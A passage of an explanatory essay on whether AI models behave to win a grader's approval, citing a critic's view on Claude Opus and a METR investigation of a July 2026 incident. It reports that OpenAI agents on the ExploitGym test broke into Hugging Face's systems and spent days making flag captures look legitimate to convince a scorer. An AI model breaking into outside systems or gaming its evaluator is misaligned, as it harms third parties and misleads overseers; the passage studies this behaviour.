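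A critic in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes that models adapt to a grader's wishes, arguing that Claude Opus behaves as if it were obeying an urge. If it were trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a dim judge, it should change its behaviour when it learns that the behaviour does neither, but the critic finds it nearly impossible to make it change. A reply in the same discussion cites the experiment with invented documents. The two may be describing different models and settings. A habit left over from training would resist new information, while an estimate of approval should respond to it, as the late o3 checkpoint did.

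The largest body of such reasoning comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, covers about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a specified weakness to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR concludes that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

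The agents acted on the approval they expected from the scorer. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the flag for any task, but they kept working because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the scorer would have accepted the flags.

An agent that cared about solving the task as intended would also have rejected those flags, but it would have had no reason to spend days looking for ways to make a capture look legitimate, as these agents did. That effort makes sense only if an agent defines success as convincing the scorer.

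METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and the agents in the incident influenced one another through a shared message board. The impossible tasks also limit what the case can show about ordinary reasoning, because they had no right answer and the only possible success was the scorer's approval. In the board's first hours, most messages had been about valid solutions.
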